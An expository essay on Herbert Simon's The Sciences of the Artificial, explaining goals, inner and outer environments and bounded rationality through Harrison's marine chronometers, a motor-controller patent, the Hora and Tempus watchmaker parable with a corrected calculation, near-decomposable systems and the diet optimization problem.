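# Herbert Simon's sciences of the artificial: goals, inner environments and outer environments in design

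## What Simon meant by a science of the artificial

Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969; third edition 1996) is about whether things made for a purpose can have a science of their own, as rocks and gases do. Simon (1916–2001) was an American who trained as a political scientist and later worked in economics, psychology and computer science. He received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1978 for his research on how organizations make decisions. In the book, Simon argues that clocks, business firms, computer programs and much of human thinking belong to one family, because each owes its form to a goal and to the surroundings it had to adapt to.

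The book grew out of two lecture series. Simon gave the Karl Taylor Compton lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the spring of 1968 and published them the next year with "The Architecture of Complexity", his 1962 essay on hierarchic systems. In 1980 he gave the H. Rowan Gaither lectures at the University of California, Berkeley, on economics, memory and learning, and social planning. He alternated the two series in the second edition, published in 1981, with the Compton lectures as chapters 1, 3 and 5 and the Gaither lectures as chapters 2, 4 and 6. He compared the result to a fugue. The third edition updated the material on psychology and design and added a chapter on rival theories of complexity.

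### Things that could have been otherwise

A natural science describes the properties of a class of objects and how they behave and interact. Its findings have an air of necessity. A stone, for example, falls the same way whatever anyone wants. Simon stresses that artifacts obey the same laws, and says that a ploughed field is no more part of nature than an asphalt street, and no less. But those laws do not settle why the field is there. People made it because they wanted to eat, and they would have made something else if they had wanted something else or lived somewhere else. Simon calls this dependence on people's goals and surroundings contingency.

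For Simon, the real problem in studying artifacts was how anyone can make empirical claims at all about systems that would have been quite different in different circumstances. Suppose someone carefully records how a government office handles its files. The next year the legislature changes the office's duties, the office changes its procedures, and the record is out of date. The record was accurate, but it is no help in understanding the next case. Other people thought the difficulty lay in separating description from prescription when a system has goals, but Simon disagreed.

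Simon first met the problem in public administration, the subject of his doctoral thesis and of the book he made from it, *Administrative Behavior* (1947). In the book, he compared administration to acting. A good actor knows his role and plays it, but roles differ greatly in content, and the performance depends on both the play and the acting. The problem was how a theory of administration could contain more than rules for good acting. Textbooks of the time offered rules, but these tended to come in contradictory pairs. For example, the advice to keep the number of subordinates under each manager small is hard to reconcile with the equally respectable advice to keep the number of management layers small.

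His answer is that the regularities come from the limits on how well a system can adapt. A system with no such limits would do whatever its goal required in its surroundings, and if the surroundings changed, its behaviour would change to match. An observer could learn a great deal about the surroundings by watching it, but nothing about the system itself. Simon thought economists had imagined such a system in "economic man", who always finds the best choice open to him. Economic man's behaviour shows what his circumstances require of him, but not how his mind works.

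A real system can remember only so much, calculate only so fast, or bear only so much weight. At some point its behavior departs from what the goal and the surroundings call for. The size and shape of that departure depend on the system itself, and an investigator can discover them. Simon's example is a bridge. In ordinary use it behaves as a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and we learn the physical properties of its materials only when someone overloads it.

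The same idea is already in *Administrative Behavior*. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note on that book, quotes Simon's argument that without limits to human rationality, administrative theory "would be barren", since it would consist of one precept, always to choose the alternative that best achieves your goals. But rationality is limited, and the limits shift with the organization around the person deciding. Theorists can therefore study these limits, and administrators can design surroundings in which people choose as rationally as is practicable. The usual name for Simon's view is bounded rationality, meaning goal-directed choice limited by the chooser's knowledge, memory and computing power. Such a chooser will often "satisfice", or take an option that is good enough.

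This gives a science of administrators a basis, but some contingency remains. A bridge's breaking load is necessary only given its steel, and a designer can change it by choosing another alloy. The argument fits human beings better, because nobody can choose a different memory. A limit found in one office will therefore probably be found in the next. That may be one reason why so much of a book about artifacts is about psychology.

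Simon's first chapter also describes a second kind of knowledge, which comes from a system's surroundings rather than its limits. Many Arctic animals have white fur. Someone who knows that the ground is snowy, and that the animals are often hostile to one another and hunt or hide by sight, can predict the colour while knowing almost nothing else about their biology. Simon adds that explaining the colour also requires natural selection or some equivalent mechanism. The prediction works because the animals are well adapted to their surroundings. The two kinds of knowledge depend on each other, because predictions from the surroundings hold until the system reaches a limit, and we can only find that limit by studying the system.

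### Four marks and three terms

The word "artificial" needed some cleaning before use. Simon's dictionary gave "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among its synonyms, and he asks the reader to take it neutrally, as man-made. He then lists four marks that set the artificial apart from the natural:

1. Human beings synthesize artificial things, though not always or usually with full forethought.
2. Artificial things may imitate the appearance of natural things while lacking their reality in one or many respects.
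3. One can characterize artificial things by their functions, their goals and their adaptation.
4. People often discuss artificial things, particularly while designing them, in imperatives as well as in descriptions.

Because of the proviso in the first mark, maize and cattle count as artifacts, though no early farmer had a modern cow in mind. Not every artifact has the second mark. Coloured glass imitates sapphire, but a clock imitates nothing in particular. Most of the theory rests on the third mark, which is also the one that doesn't exclude natural things. A bird is adapted to flight as an aeroplane is, and Simon says outright that his way of viewing artifacts applies equally well to living things that have evolved. The book therefore shifts between two senses of "artificial", "made by people" and "fitted to its surroundings by a purpose". In the second sense, which is wider and more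 useful, an artifact is a thing shaped, by people or by some adaptive process, to serve a purpose in given surroundings.

"Synthesize", in the first mark, contrasts with "analyze", a distinction Simon takes from ordinary talk about engineering. A scientist analyzes something that already exists to explain its properties, while an engineer starts with the desired properties and synthesizes something that will have them. Engineers also do analysis all the time, for instance to work out whether a proposed girder will hold. But that calculation tests a candidate somebody has already thought of, and Simon wanted a science that would also cover how people come up with candidates.

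Fulfilling a purpose involves a relation among three terms, the goal, the inner environment and the outer environment. The goal is the purpose the artifact is meant to serve, which a designer may state as a condition to meet or a quantity to maximize. The inner environment is the substance and organization of the artifact itself, and the outer environment is the surroundings in which it operates. Simon calls the artifact an "interface", or meeting point, between the two environments, and it serves its purpose if they suit each other. One can correct a bad fit either by changing the artifact or by moving it to surroundings that suit it better.

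A sundial's goal, for example, is to tell the time. Its inner environment is a marked plate and a rod that casts a shadow, and its outer environment is the sky over the place where it stands. Simon notes that a sundial works better in Phoenix than in cloudier Boston, and not at all in an Arctic winter. The dial itself may be identical in all three places. The rod of an ordinary garden sundial also has to slope at an angle equal to the local latitude, so a dial made for Phoenix will mostly show the wrong time in Boston even on a cloudless day. The fault lies in the mismatch between the dial and its location rather than in either one alone.

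Natural science applies to two of these terms. Metallurgy and geometry describe the dial, and astronomy and meteorology describe the sky, but we can't learn from any of them that people want to know the time.

### "Is" and "ought"

The fourth mark, the use of imperatives, comes with goals. Simon writes that the designer is concerned with how things ought to be "in order to attain goals, and to function". For example, a sundial's rod ought to slope at 42 degrees if the dial is to tell the time in Boston, and given that goal, the correct slope is a matter of fact about shadows.

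In a footnote to the first chapter, Simon separates studying a goal from endorsing it. He holds that "ought" is irreducible to "is", meaning that no collection of facts alone yields a conclusion about what should be done, and he calls this the "pristine empiricist's position". He also holds that this position is entirely consistent with treating goal-seeking systems, natural or artificial, as phenomena, "without commitment to their goals". For example, one can establish that a certain pick opens a certain lock, and explain how, without wanting any door opened. A science of the artificial therefore studies goals as facts about systems, without judging whether anyone should have them.

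Simon refers the reader to *Administrative Behavior* for the distinction between fact and value, which runs through that book's whole analysis. As Simonsen quotes it, "value" there refers to oughts, "however certain", and "fact" to is'es, "however conjectural". A wild guess about next year's budget is therefore still a factual premise, and an undisputed conviction that public parks should be clean is still a value premise. One of Simon's examples is a park foreman who has to choose between cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. His facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs, and his values are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that law and society set for him. He can't choose between the tasks using the facts alone.

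Simon kept to this view. In a later passage that Spender (2024) uses as an epigraph in *Simon and Knight*, he says that reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied premises, which must include both "should's" and "is's". He also calls reason "wholly instrumental", in a passage quoted in Smus's reading notes on Simon, because we cannot use it to choose our goals, only, at best, to work out how to reach them.

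Diamantopoulos (2007) argues that it is almost impossible to strictly separate the ethical and factual sides of an administrative or economic decision, and that even efficiency, which Simon treated as a factual matter, belongs to the decision as a whole. Simon had already conceded part of this point. In the passage Simonsen cites, he wrote that analysing a decision as a chain of means and ends does not successfully separate the two elements. He proposed three steps instead: list the alternatives, determine the consequences of each, and then compare the sets of consequences, with values entering at the third step. This seems too tidy, since what a person cares about surely affects which alternatives they list. But the objection concerns how people deliberate and does not refute the logical claim that "ought" does not follow from "is". Simon needs only that claim and some way of telling what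 a system's goal is to study the system without endorsing it.

He could point to an older paper, cited in the same footnote, for a way of telling. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to restore purpose as a scientific concept. Scientists had dropped teleology, explanation by purpose, largely because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with some other object or event. It reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Its example of a machine with purpose built in is a target-seeking torpedo. Signals from the target correct the torpedo's course as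 it runs, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the past. An observer can study all this, including how an over-correcting machine swings wider and wider and misses, without taking a view on whether the torpedo should hit.

Simon's notion of purpose is broader than that of Rosenblueth and colleagues. They grant that someone designs a clock with a purpose, but they deny that its running is purposeful, because there is no final condition toward which the movement strives. Simon counts a clock as a clear case of an artifact, since he requires only that it be adapted to a goal, whether or not any mechanism inside it registers that goal. The statement that an artifact "has" a goal can thus be a claim about its workings or about its maker, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The two accounts also use "functional" differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "functional"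 analysis to mean the study of an object's internal organization, while a "functional explanation" in Simon explains an object by its purpose and calls mainly for knowledge of its surroundings.

### The complaint about professional schools

In the preface to the second edition, Simon says that engineering, medicine, business, architecture and painting are concerned with how things might be, "in short, with design". Yet professional schools had largely stopped teaching it. In the fifth chapter, he complains that engineering schools had turned into schools of physics and mathematics, and that medical schools had moved toward biology and business schools toward mathematics. He blamed the universities' wish for academic respectability, because what people then knew about design looked intuitive and rather like a set of recipes next to physics.

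The first half of the book is meant to supply the remedy. A profession can have its own theory, distinct from the sciences it borrows from, only if empirical knowledge of contingent things is possible, so Simon thinks a science of design and a science of the artificial "stand or fall together". The Compton lectures were a fitting place for this argument because Compton had been a distinguished engineering educator.

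Simon meant his science to serve a very large group of people, since he counted as a designer anyone who "devises courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones". By this definition, a doctor choosing a treatment and a manager drawing up a sales plan are both designers. Huppatz (2015), in *Revisiting Herbert Simon’s ‘Science of Design’*, observes that the book became a seminal text for researchers who wanted both scientific status for design and the most inclusive possible definition of a designer. He likens it to the earlier Design Methods movement, whose members saw design more as solving problems than as making physical objects.

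Schön (1993), in *Learning to Design and Designing to Learn*, criticizes Simon but accepts much of this. He counts legal arguments and medical diagnoses as designed things, and he strongly agrees that a science of design is the proper foundation for professional education. But he rejects Simon's "instrumental view of designing". Simon's definition invites that complaint, because the word "preferred" suggests that the preference exists before the work begins. One can accept that "ought" does not follow from "is" and still doubt that designers, or their clients, know what they want at the outset. Simon addressed goals that change during the work in his 1980 lecture on social planning.

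## Ship's clocks and motor controllers: physical artifacts between two environments

In 1714 the British government set an unusually exact goal when it offered £20,000 to anyone who could find a ship's longitude, its position east or west, to within thirty nautical miles. Some years before, an English fleet that didn't know its position had run onto the Scilly Islands, with the loss of 2,000 men. John Harrison (1693–1776), a self-taught clockmaker from the north of England, spent decades on a clock that would meet the government's goal. Simon uses the ship's clock as an example of an artifact fitted to difficult surroundings, and points out that it needed many delicate properties that make little or no difference to a clock on land.

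### Three seconds a day

A difference in longitude corresponds to a difference in local time. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. Port Royal in Jamaica lies 75° 45′ west of Portsmouth, for example, so noon comes there about five hours and three minutes later. A navigator can find local noon from the sun. If he also has a clock that still keeps Portsmouth time, he can convert the difference between the two times to degrees of longitude.

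Thirty nautical miles is half a degree along the equator, or two minutes of time, so the clock may drift by two minutes over the whole voyage. On a six-week crossing, that allows slightly less than three seconds a day. The official trial to Jamaica was harder, because 81 days passed between the setting of the watch and the final check. HPDST's *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*, an online extract from a book about Harrison, puts the permitted error at 1 minute 54 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds a day.

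Harrison's pendulum clocks were already far more accurate than this on land. According to the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator, they gained or lost no more than a second a month, whereas an error of three seconds a day adds up to ninety seconds a month. So the difficulty lay almost entirely in the outer environment.

For small swings, a pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity, so a change in either at sea makes the clock run fast or slow. The length is a property of the clock, but it changes with the temperature of the room. When a steel rod warms by ten degrees Celsius, it lengthens enough to make the clock lose about five seconds a day. Harrison solved this with a "gridiron" of brass and steel rods. The steel rods lower the weight as they expand and the brass rods raise it, and because brass expands more, a shorter length of brass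 can cancel a longer length of steel.

Gravity is harder to deal with, because it is part of the surroundings. When a ship heaves, the pendulum behaves as if gravity had changed, and when the ship rolls, the pivot moves as well. Harrison's sea clocks therefore used balances driven back and forth by springs. The period of a balance is 2π√(I/κ), where I measures how hard the balance is to turn and κ is the stiffness of the spring. Both are properties of the clock itself. But using springs made temperature a worse problem, because a steel spring loses stiffness as it warms. Without compensation, a watch loses roughly ten seconds a day for every degree of warming.

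### Four machines

Harrison finished his first sea clock, now called H1, in 1735. It had two bar-shaped balances linked so that they swung in opposite directions. The National Maritime Museum's *Royal Observatory & history of astronomy* explains that a motion that affects one balance has a compensating effect on the other. In 1736 Harrison took the clock to Lisbon and back, and on the return voyage it kept time well enough for him to correct a mistake in the ship's longitude. He asked the Board of Longitude, which administered the prize, for money to build a second machine, though he could have asked for another trial.

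H2 followed in 1739, according to the Science Museum Group's *Harrison, John 1693*. It shared a flaw with its predecessor. The linkage cancels a disturbance only if the disturbance pushes the two bars in ways that offset each other, but Harrison realized that a ship's turn throws the weighted ends of both bars outward, which changes the timing of both in the same direction. He had assumed a narrower range of motions than a ship makes. He gave H3 circular balances, which have no ends to fly outward, and worked on it until 1759. But he never got them to take the same time over a wide swing as over a narrow one, so any change in the width of the swing still changed the clock's rate.

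H4, completed soon afterwards, looked like a large pocket watch. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* attributes its success to a large balance that beat faster and swung further than an ordinary watch's. H4 ticked five times a second. A ship takes several seconds to roll, so its motion has little effect on a balance that reverses so often and carries so much energy. A strip of brass and steel compensated for temperature. It bent as it warmed, which shortened the working part of the balance spring and restored the stiffness it had lost to heat. Jewelled bearings reduced friction, and another mechanism kept the watch going during winding.

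Before Harrison built his sea clocks, he and his brother James made a stable clock that needed no oil. World History Encyclopedia's *Harrison's Marine Chronometer* notes that poor lubrication was one of the main reasons clocks stopped working properly.

### What happened at Jamaica

Harrison's son William sailed for Jamaica with H4 in November 1761. On the way he predicted that the ship would sight Madeira earlier than the crew expected, and the captain was so impressed that he asked to buy the Harrisons' next timekeeper. Most accounts say that H4 was about five seconds slow when it reached Jamaica, an error of 1¼ minutes of longitude, or about 1.2 nautical miles at that latitude.

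The five-second figure is the error left after correcting for the watch's "rate", its regular daily loss. Ocean Navigator traces the figure to an anonymous pamphlet published a year later, almost certainly by James Short, an astronomer who supported Harrison. Short estimated that H4 was more than three minutes slow at Port Royal, too much to win the prize. He reported that it had lost 24 seconds in nine days at Portsmouth, or 2.66 seconds a day. Over 81 days that rate accounts for about three and a half minutes, leaving an error of 5.1 seconds.

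Allowing for a rate is reasonable, because a clock that loses exactly 2.66 seconds every day is as useful as a perfect one if the navigator adds the loss back. The goal requires a constant rate, and in practice the artifact is the watch together with a written note of its rate. But somebody has to write the note before the voyage. The Naval Historical Society of Australia calls H4's rate "declared", and the Captain Cook Society's *solving the problem of longitude* calls the allowance "predetermined". Ocean Navigator reports that neither Harrison had declared any rate to the officials, and that Short's pamphlet was the first to make the rate public. Its account is the most detailed of the three, and it fits the officials' refusal to accept Short's result. The nine-day run did come before the voyage, if Short reported it correctly, but nine days on land are weak evidence of how a watch will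 run at sea.

The test itself was also a problem, since nobody knew Jamaica's longitude to within five seconds of time. Charts and manuals of the period placed Port Royal between 32 and 60 seconds from its modern position. Short used a better figure, from a transit of Mercury observed in both London and Jamaica, but his difference between Portsmouth and Port Royal was still wrong by nine seconds. Correcting for this raises H4's error from 5.1 to 14.1 seconds. H4 would still have won easily, so the case for it at Jamaica depends mostly on whether one accepts the rate.

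The Board paid £2,500 and asked for another trial. By the time H4 sailed for Barbados in 1764, Harrison had worked out a scale of corrections for temperature. With these corrections, the watch gave the longitude to within ten nautical miles, three times better than the prize required. This is much better evidence than the five-second error in the Jamaica trial, which Jonathan Betts, a curator of horology at the National Maritime Museum, calls "next to useless".

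### Ways of shielding a clock

Simon argues that in a good design, the inner system stays in a constant relation to the goal even when most features of the surroundings vary widely. Biologists call this homeostasis. A ship's clock achieves it if the hands show the correct time however the ship moves. Simon says designers can achieve it through passive insulation, negative feedback and predictive adaptation, alone or in combination. He does not classify Harrison's devices this way, but most of them fit one of these categories.

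Passive insulation keeps a disturbance out, or makes it too small to matter, without measuring anything. The linked balances of H1 and the fast, energetic balance of H4 both work this way. The method works only if the designer knows which disturbances to expect, and H2 was vulnerable to one that its designer had not anticipated.

Predictive adaptation uses a known regularity to counter a disturbance before it causes an error. H4's strip of brass and steel is a simple case. Harrison made the prediction when he chose the strip's dimensions, by assuming that a given rise in temperature would always soften the spring by a given amount. The strip responds only to temperature, so if it corrects too much, nothing in the watch reverses the error. The scale of corrections for the Barbados voyage was based on the same reasoning, but a person did the arithmetic.

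Negative feedback means measuring the error and acting to reduce it. A thermostat does this when it turns on the heating in a cold room. The great advantage over prediction is that the designer need not know why the room is cold. However, a ship's clock cannot use feedback to keep Portsmouth time in mid-ocean, because it would need a separate source of Portsmouth time, which would make the clock largely unnecessary. Feedback becomes possible again in a port of known longitude, where a navigator can find the clock's error from the sun. The clock's lack of feedback is also why Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could call a torpedo purposeful and deny that a clock is.

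### Different insides, same result

We can often predict features of a well-adapted system, such as the white fur of Arctic animals, without knowing much about its inner environment. Simon concludes from this that quite different inner environments can achieve the same goal in the same surroundings, a relation called functional equivalence. His examples include weight-driven and battery-driven clocks, and electrical relays and transistors.

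Simon gives the example of a device that counts to a thousand. It needs at least a thousand distinct states, and it must stay in each one until a signal moves it to the next. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc would work, since a full circle holds 1,080 notches. Ten on-off switches would also work, since they have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. With a suitable converter to turn outside signals into internal ones, either device can count anything.

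The equivalence can be mathematical. A weight on a damped spring obeys the equation mx″ + cx′ + kx = 0, where x is the weight's displacement, m its mass, c the damping and k the spring's stiffness. The charge q in a simple electrical circuit obeys Lq″ + Rq′ + q/C = 0, where L is the circuit's inductance, R its resistance and C its capacitance. These are the same equation with different letters, so an engineer can study the spring by building the circuit.

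Two timekeepers can be equivalent in some surroundings but not in others. H4 and a good pendulum clock both keep excellent time on a mantelpiece, but they are not equivalent on a ship. Eclipses of Jupiter's moons could in principle have replaced Harrison's clock, since astronomers can predict their times and print them in a table, but few people could keep a telescope on Jupiter from a heaving deck. Our own Moon's path among the stars was easier to observe, but the mathematics was beyond most seamen. So whether two methods are equivalent also depends partly on who will use them.

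### A motor controller described by what it does

Simon finds the same way of thinking in engineers' own language, and quotes a United States patent for a motor controller granted to Arthur Simon in June 1919. Herbert Simon doesn't identify the patentee, who was almost certainly his father. *Herbert Simon*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, describes his father as an electrical engineer who invented and designed electrical control gear and later also became a patent attorney. Drucker (2024) gives the father's name as Arthur Carl Simon.

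The patent's opening claim lists "reversing means", "field-weakening means" and a further means that connects them. A motor's turning force is proportional to the strength of its magnetic field multiplied by the current in its rotating part. For a given voltage, its speed is roughly inversely proportional to the field. A strong field is therefore best for starting a heavy load, and a weaker one for running fast. The connecting means keeps the field at full strength while the motor starts, then weakens it by an amount that depends on the setting of the reversing means. The claim does not specify any particular switch or coil, so it covers any parts that do these things and are connected in this way.

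Writing like this has a legal purpose, since a competitor could avoid a claim that named one kind of switch by using another. Patent language is therefore not quite neutral evidence of how engineers think, but the tactic works only because other switches would do the job. An earlier patent, *Power-driven machinery*, shows how different the parts can be. It covers a motor that drives a planer, a machine tool whose bed carries metal back and forth under a cutter. Adjustable stops on the bed push a sliding bar, and a pin on the bar swings a forked switch arm that reverses the motor's connections. In Arthur Simon's arrangement, projections called lugs on the bed strike a lever on the frame, and a link carries the movement to a second lever, which turns the controller's main shaft. Both mechanisms reverse the bed at the end of each stroke.

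When the motor drives a planer, it reverses each time a lug on the bed reaches the lever, so its movements over time depend on the distance between the lugs. A machinist can move the lugs closer together to get shorter strokes and more frequent reversals without knowing anything about magnetic fields. Someone watching only the motor could learn a good deal about the planer, just as an observer of "economic man" learns mainly about his circumstances.

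This is true only as long as the motor can keep up. Suppose, for illustration, that the bed travels at half a metre a second and each reversal takes half a second. If we ignore the distance covered while the bed slows down, a full cycle takes 2d/v + 2r seconds, where d is the length of the stroke, v is the speed and r is the time for one reversal. A cycle takes nine seconds with a two-metre stroke and 1.4 seconds with a ten-centimetre stroke, and reversing takes one second of each. The cycle time therefore depends mostly on where the machinist put the lugs when the stroke is long, and mostly on the motor when it is short. An observer could find the time for two reversals without opening the casing by plotting cycle time against stroke length and extending the line back to a stroke of zero.

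Simon says that in such a case the properties of the inner system "show through". The motor takes time to reverse because its moving parts have momentum and its magnetic field cannot change instantly. An operator also cannot just reverse the supply at full speed, because the spinning motor's own voltage would then add to the supply instead of opposing it, and the resulting current could damage the motor. No wording in a patent claim can remove these limits. Simon remarks that "means for scratching diamonds" is a good design objective, but nobody has a design until they find a material hard enough to do it.

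Only the properties of the inner environment that limit performance show in an artifact's behavior. An observer can learn about momentum and magnetism from the short strokes, but not about how long the bearings will last. Similarly, a drift in H4's rate with temperature was evidence about its spring and metal strip, but not about the quality of its gears.

### Two watchmakers

The machinist can ignore the magnetic field, and the motor's designer can ignore most of what happens on the planer. In a footnote, Simon suggests that we should expect to be able to separate inside from outside, to some degree, in all large and complex systems, including natural ones. He refers the reader to his older essay, *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), where he uses "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not anyone is in charge. He uses a parable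 to explain why such systems might be common.

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of 1,000 parts each. Customers telephone often, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

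Simon supposes that there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. He then estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora per watch, by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one. This gives 1/111.
- Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora about 5. This gives 20.
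- Tempus completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000044, while Hora completes about nine assemblies in ten. This gives about 20,000.

The estimate is about twice too high. Saltzer (1996), in *6.033--Computer System Engineering*, a set of teaching notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the mistake and Tom Leighton with the correct analysis. Let p be the chance of an interruption and S(k) the average number of steps needed to get k parts together, counting every attempt to add a part as a step. To reach k parts, a watchmaker must first assemble k − 1 of them and then try to add one more. The try succeeds with probability 1 − p, so he needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and he has to rebuild the first k − 1 parts before each one. Therefore

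S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1) / (1 − p), with S(0) = 0.

Working upwards from zero gives

S(k) = (1/(1 − p)ᵏ − 1) / p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs S(1,000), or 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs S(10), or 10.57 steps, for each of his 111 assemblies, or about 1,174 in total. Tempus therefore needs a little under 2,000 times as many steps as Hora.

Simon's figures for Tempus are correct, since about 23,000 attempts at 100 steps each come to 2.3 million steps. His error is in the calculation for Hora, where he in effect counts five steps per attempt. An interrupted attempt takes five steps, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten. At five steps each, Hora would finish his watch in about 610 steps, although joining the pieces takes 1,110 even without interruptions.

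The factor of two hardly matters to Simon's argument. It matters more that the result depends so heavily on the telephone, as the same formula shows for other values of p:

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus, steps per watch | Hora, steps per watch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 29,857 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,974 |

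Without interruptions, Tempus is faster than Hora because he has no subassemblies to join. Hora overtakes him once the chance of interruption passes about one in 5,000. Hierarchy is therefore an inner environment suited to an outer environment with interruptions. Saltzer lists other drawbacks of hierarchy that Simon leaves out. For example, a hierarchy may rule out a function that somebody needs, and the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

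Simon meant the parable mainly as a lesson about evolution. Complex things arise by chance from simple ones much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. An earlier calculation by H. Jacobson, which left out such forms, had made the time needed for life to evolve look improbably long. Simon warns against taking his own number seriously in biology, since the model's assumptions are unrealistic, but he still concludes that hierarchies are common in nature because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. Some systems are hierarchical for other reasons. Saltzer gives the example of internet names such as ginger.lcs.mit.edu. Their levels let a central office hand over the naming of computers within "edu" to somebody else, who can hand over "mit" in turn, and aren't there to save anyone from rebuilding the names after an interruption.

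### Near-decomposability

The parable explains why a system might be built in parts, but not why we can study one part without studying the rest. That depends on how the parts behave once they are assembled. The wheels of Hora's finished watch mesh, so if one jams, they all stop, no matter how stable each subassembly was on its own.

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. Each part therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through some total or average of what they do.

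Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose it has two rooms with two cubicles each. The cubicles in one room start at 10 and 20 degrees, and those in the other at 30 and 40. After a few hours, the first room is at about 15 degrees throughout and the second at about 35. After many days, the whole building is close to 25.

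We can write this as equations in which the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate Σ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ), where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. Suppose rᵢⱼ is 1 per hour through a partition, 0.01 per hour through the wall between the two adjoining cubicles of different rooms, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. The temperature difference within a room then halves about every 20 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes nearly three days to halve. If we list the coefficients in a square table, with cubicles of the same room next to each other, the large numbers all fall in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is small or zero. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had studied such systems in a 1961 paper, and Simon reports a proof that any system with such a table has both properties.

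After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change. Someone studying one room can represent the other by its average temperature and ignore its cubicles. A designer makes the same simplification when describing the outer environment with a few quantities. For H4, a range of temperatures and a range of motions were enough to describe the ship and the ocean.

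The simplification fails if the links between parts are not weak. Simon admits that the economy is an awkward case, because household consumption has strong links with nearly every industry. He has to treat it separately, although most prices depend mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages. The simplification can also fail over longer periods. After an hour, one can ignore the temperature of the other room, but after a week it matters as much as that of one's own room. Weak links can also become strong, as when somebody props open the door between the rooms, and then the old division into blocks no longer describes the building.

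Simon concedes that near-decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all imaginable systems, but he claims that they are common in the actual world. Chemistry supports him well. The bonds that hold atoms together within a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can form between molecules, so it makes sense to treat molecules as units. The evidence is weaker where the investigator draws the boundaries. Saltzer says that the weather is a large system that is not hierarchical, and that meteorologists model it in levels only to make the model tractable.

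## The cheapest adequate diet: goals and environments as a mathematical problem

A designer who can describe the surroundings by a few quantities may be able to calculate how to fit an artifact to them. In the fifth chapter of his book, Simon restates his three terms using optimization, the mathematics of finding the largest or smallest value of something under given conditions. His main example is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a set of nutritional needs.

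The shopper can choose how much of each food to buy. Simon calls quantities of this kind command variables. She has to take the prices and nutritional contents of the foods as they are, and these are the environmental parameters. The goal comes in two parts. A utility function gives every possible diet a score, here its cost with a minus sign, and constraints rule out any diet that fails to meet the needs. If c stands for the command variables and e for the environmental parameters, the general problem is to

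choose c to maximize U(c, e), subject to gᵢ(c, e) ≥ 0 for each constraint i.

A designer who knows e only as a set of probabilities can maximize the expected, or average, value of U instead.

The outer environment corresponds to e, but the inner environment is harder to place. In his general statement, Simon represents it by the set of available actions, while in the diet problem he says that the constraints characterize it. *The Science of Design*, a set of UC San Diego lecture slides on the chapter, shows that his diagram of the problem instead labels the constraints "ends", the command variables "means" and the parameters "laws". Treating the constraints as inner environment or as ends makes some sense in both cases, since the eater's body needs iron and meeting that need is part of the diet's purpose. The arithmetic is the same under either description, but finding out why a diet failed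 requires asking whether the mistake was about the food, the eater or the goal.

### Two foods

Suppose there are only two foods, and a portion costs 3 for food x and 2 for food y. The shopper needs 12 units of one nutrient and 10 of another. A portion of x has 4 units of the first and 1 of the second, and a portion of y has 1 and 2. She therefore wants to minimize 3x + 2y, subject to

4x + y ≥ 12 and x + 2y ≥ 10,

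where neither x nor y can be negative. All the expressions are linear, which means that doubling a quantity doubles its effect. On a graph, the adequate diets fill a region with straight edges, and at least one of its corners is as cheap as any point in it. This region has three corners, so we can compare them directly:

| Diet | Cost if y costs 2 | Cost if y costs 4 | Cost if y costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
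| 12 portions of y | 24 | 48 | 84 |
| 2 of x and 4 of y | 14 | 22 | 34 |
| 10 portions of x | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At the original prices, the best plan is two portions of x and four of y, at a cost of 14. We can also prove this without checking the corners. If we multiply the first constraint by 4/7 and the second by 5/7 and add them, the left side becomes 3x + 2y, which is the cost, and the right side becomes 14. So no adequate diet can cost less than 14.

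The plan stays the same when the price of y doubles to 4, and indeed at any price between 0.75 and 6. This qualifies Simon's idea that we can infer a well-adapted system's surroundings from its behaviour. Someone who knew what the foods contained could work out this shopper's needs exactly from her basket, but would learn little about the price of y.

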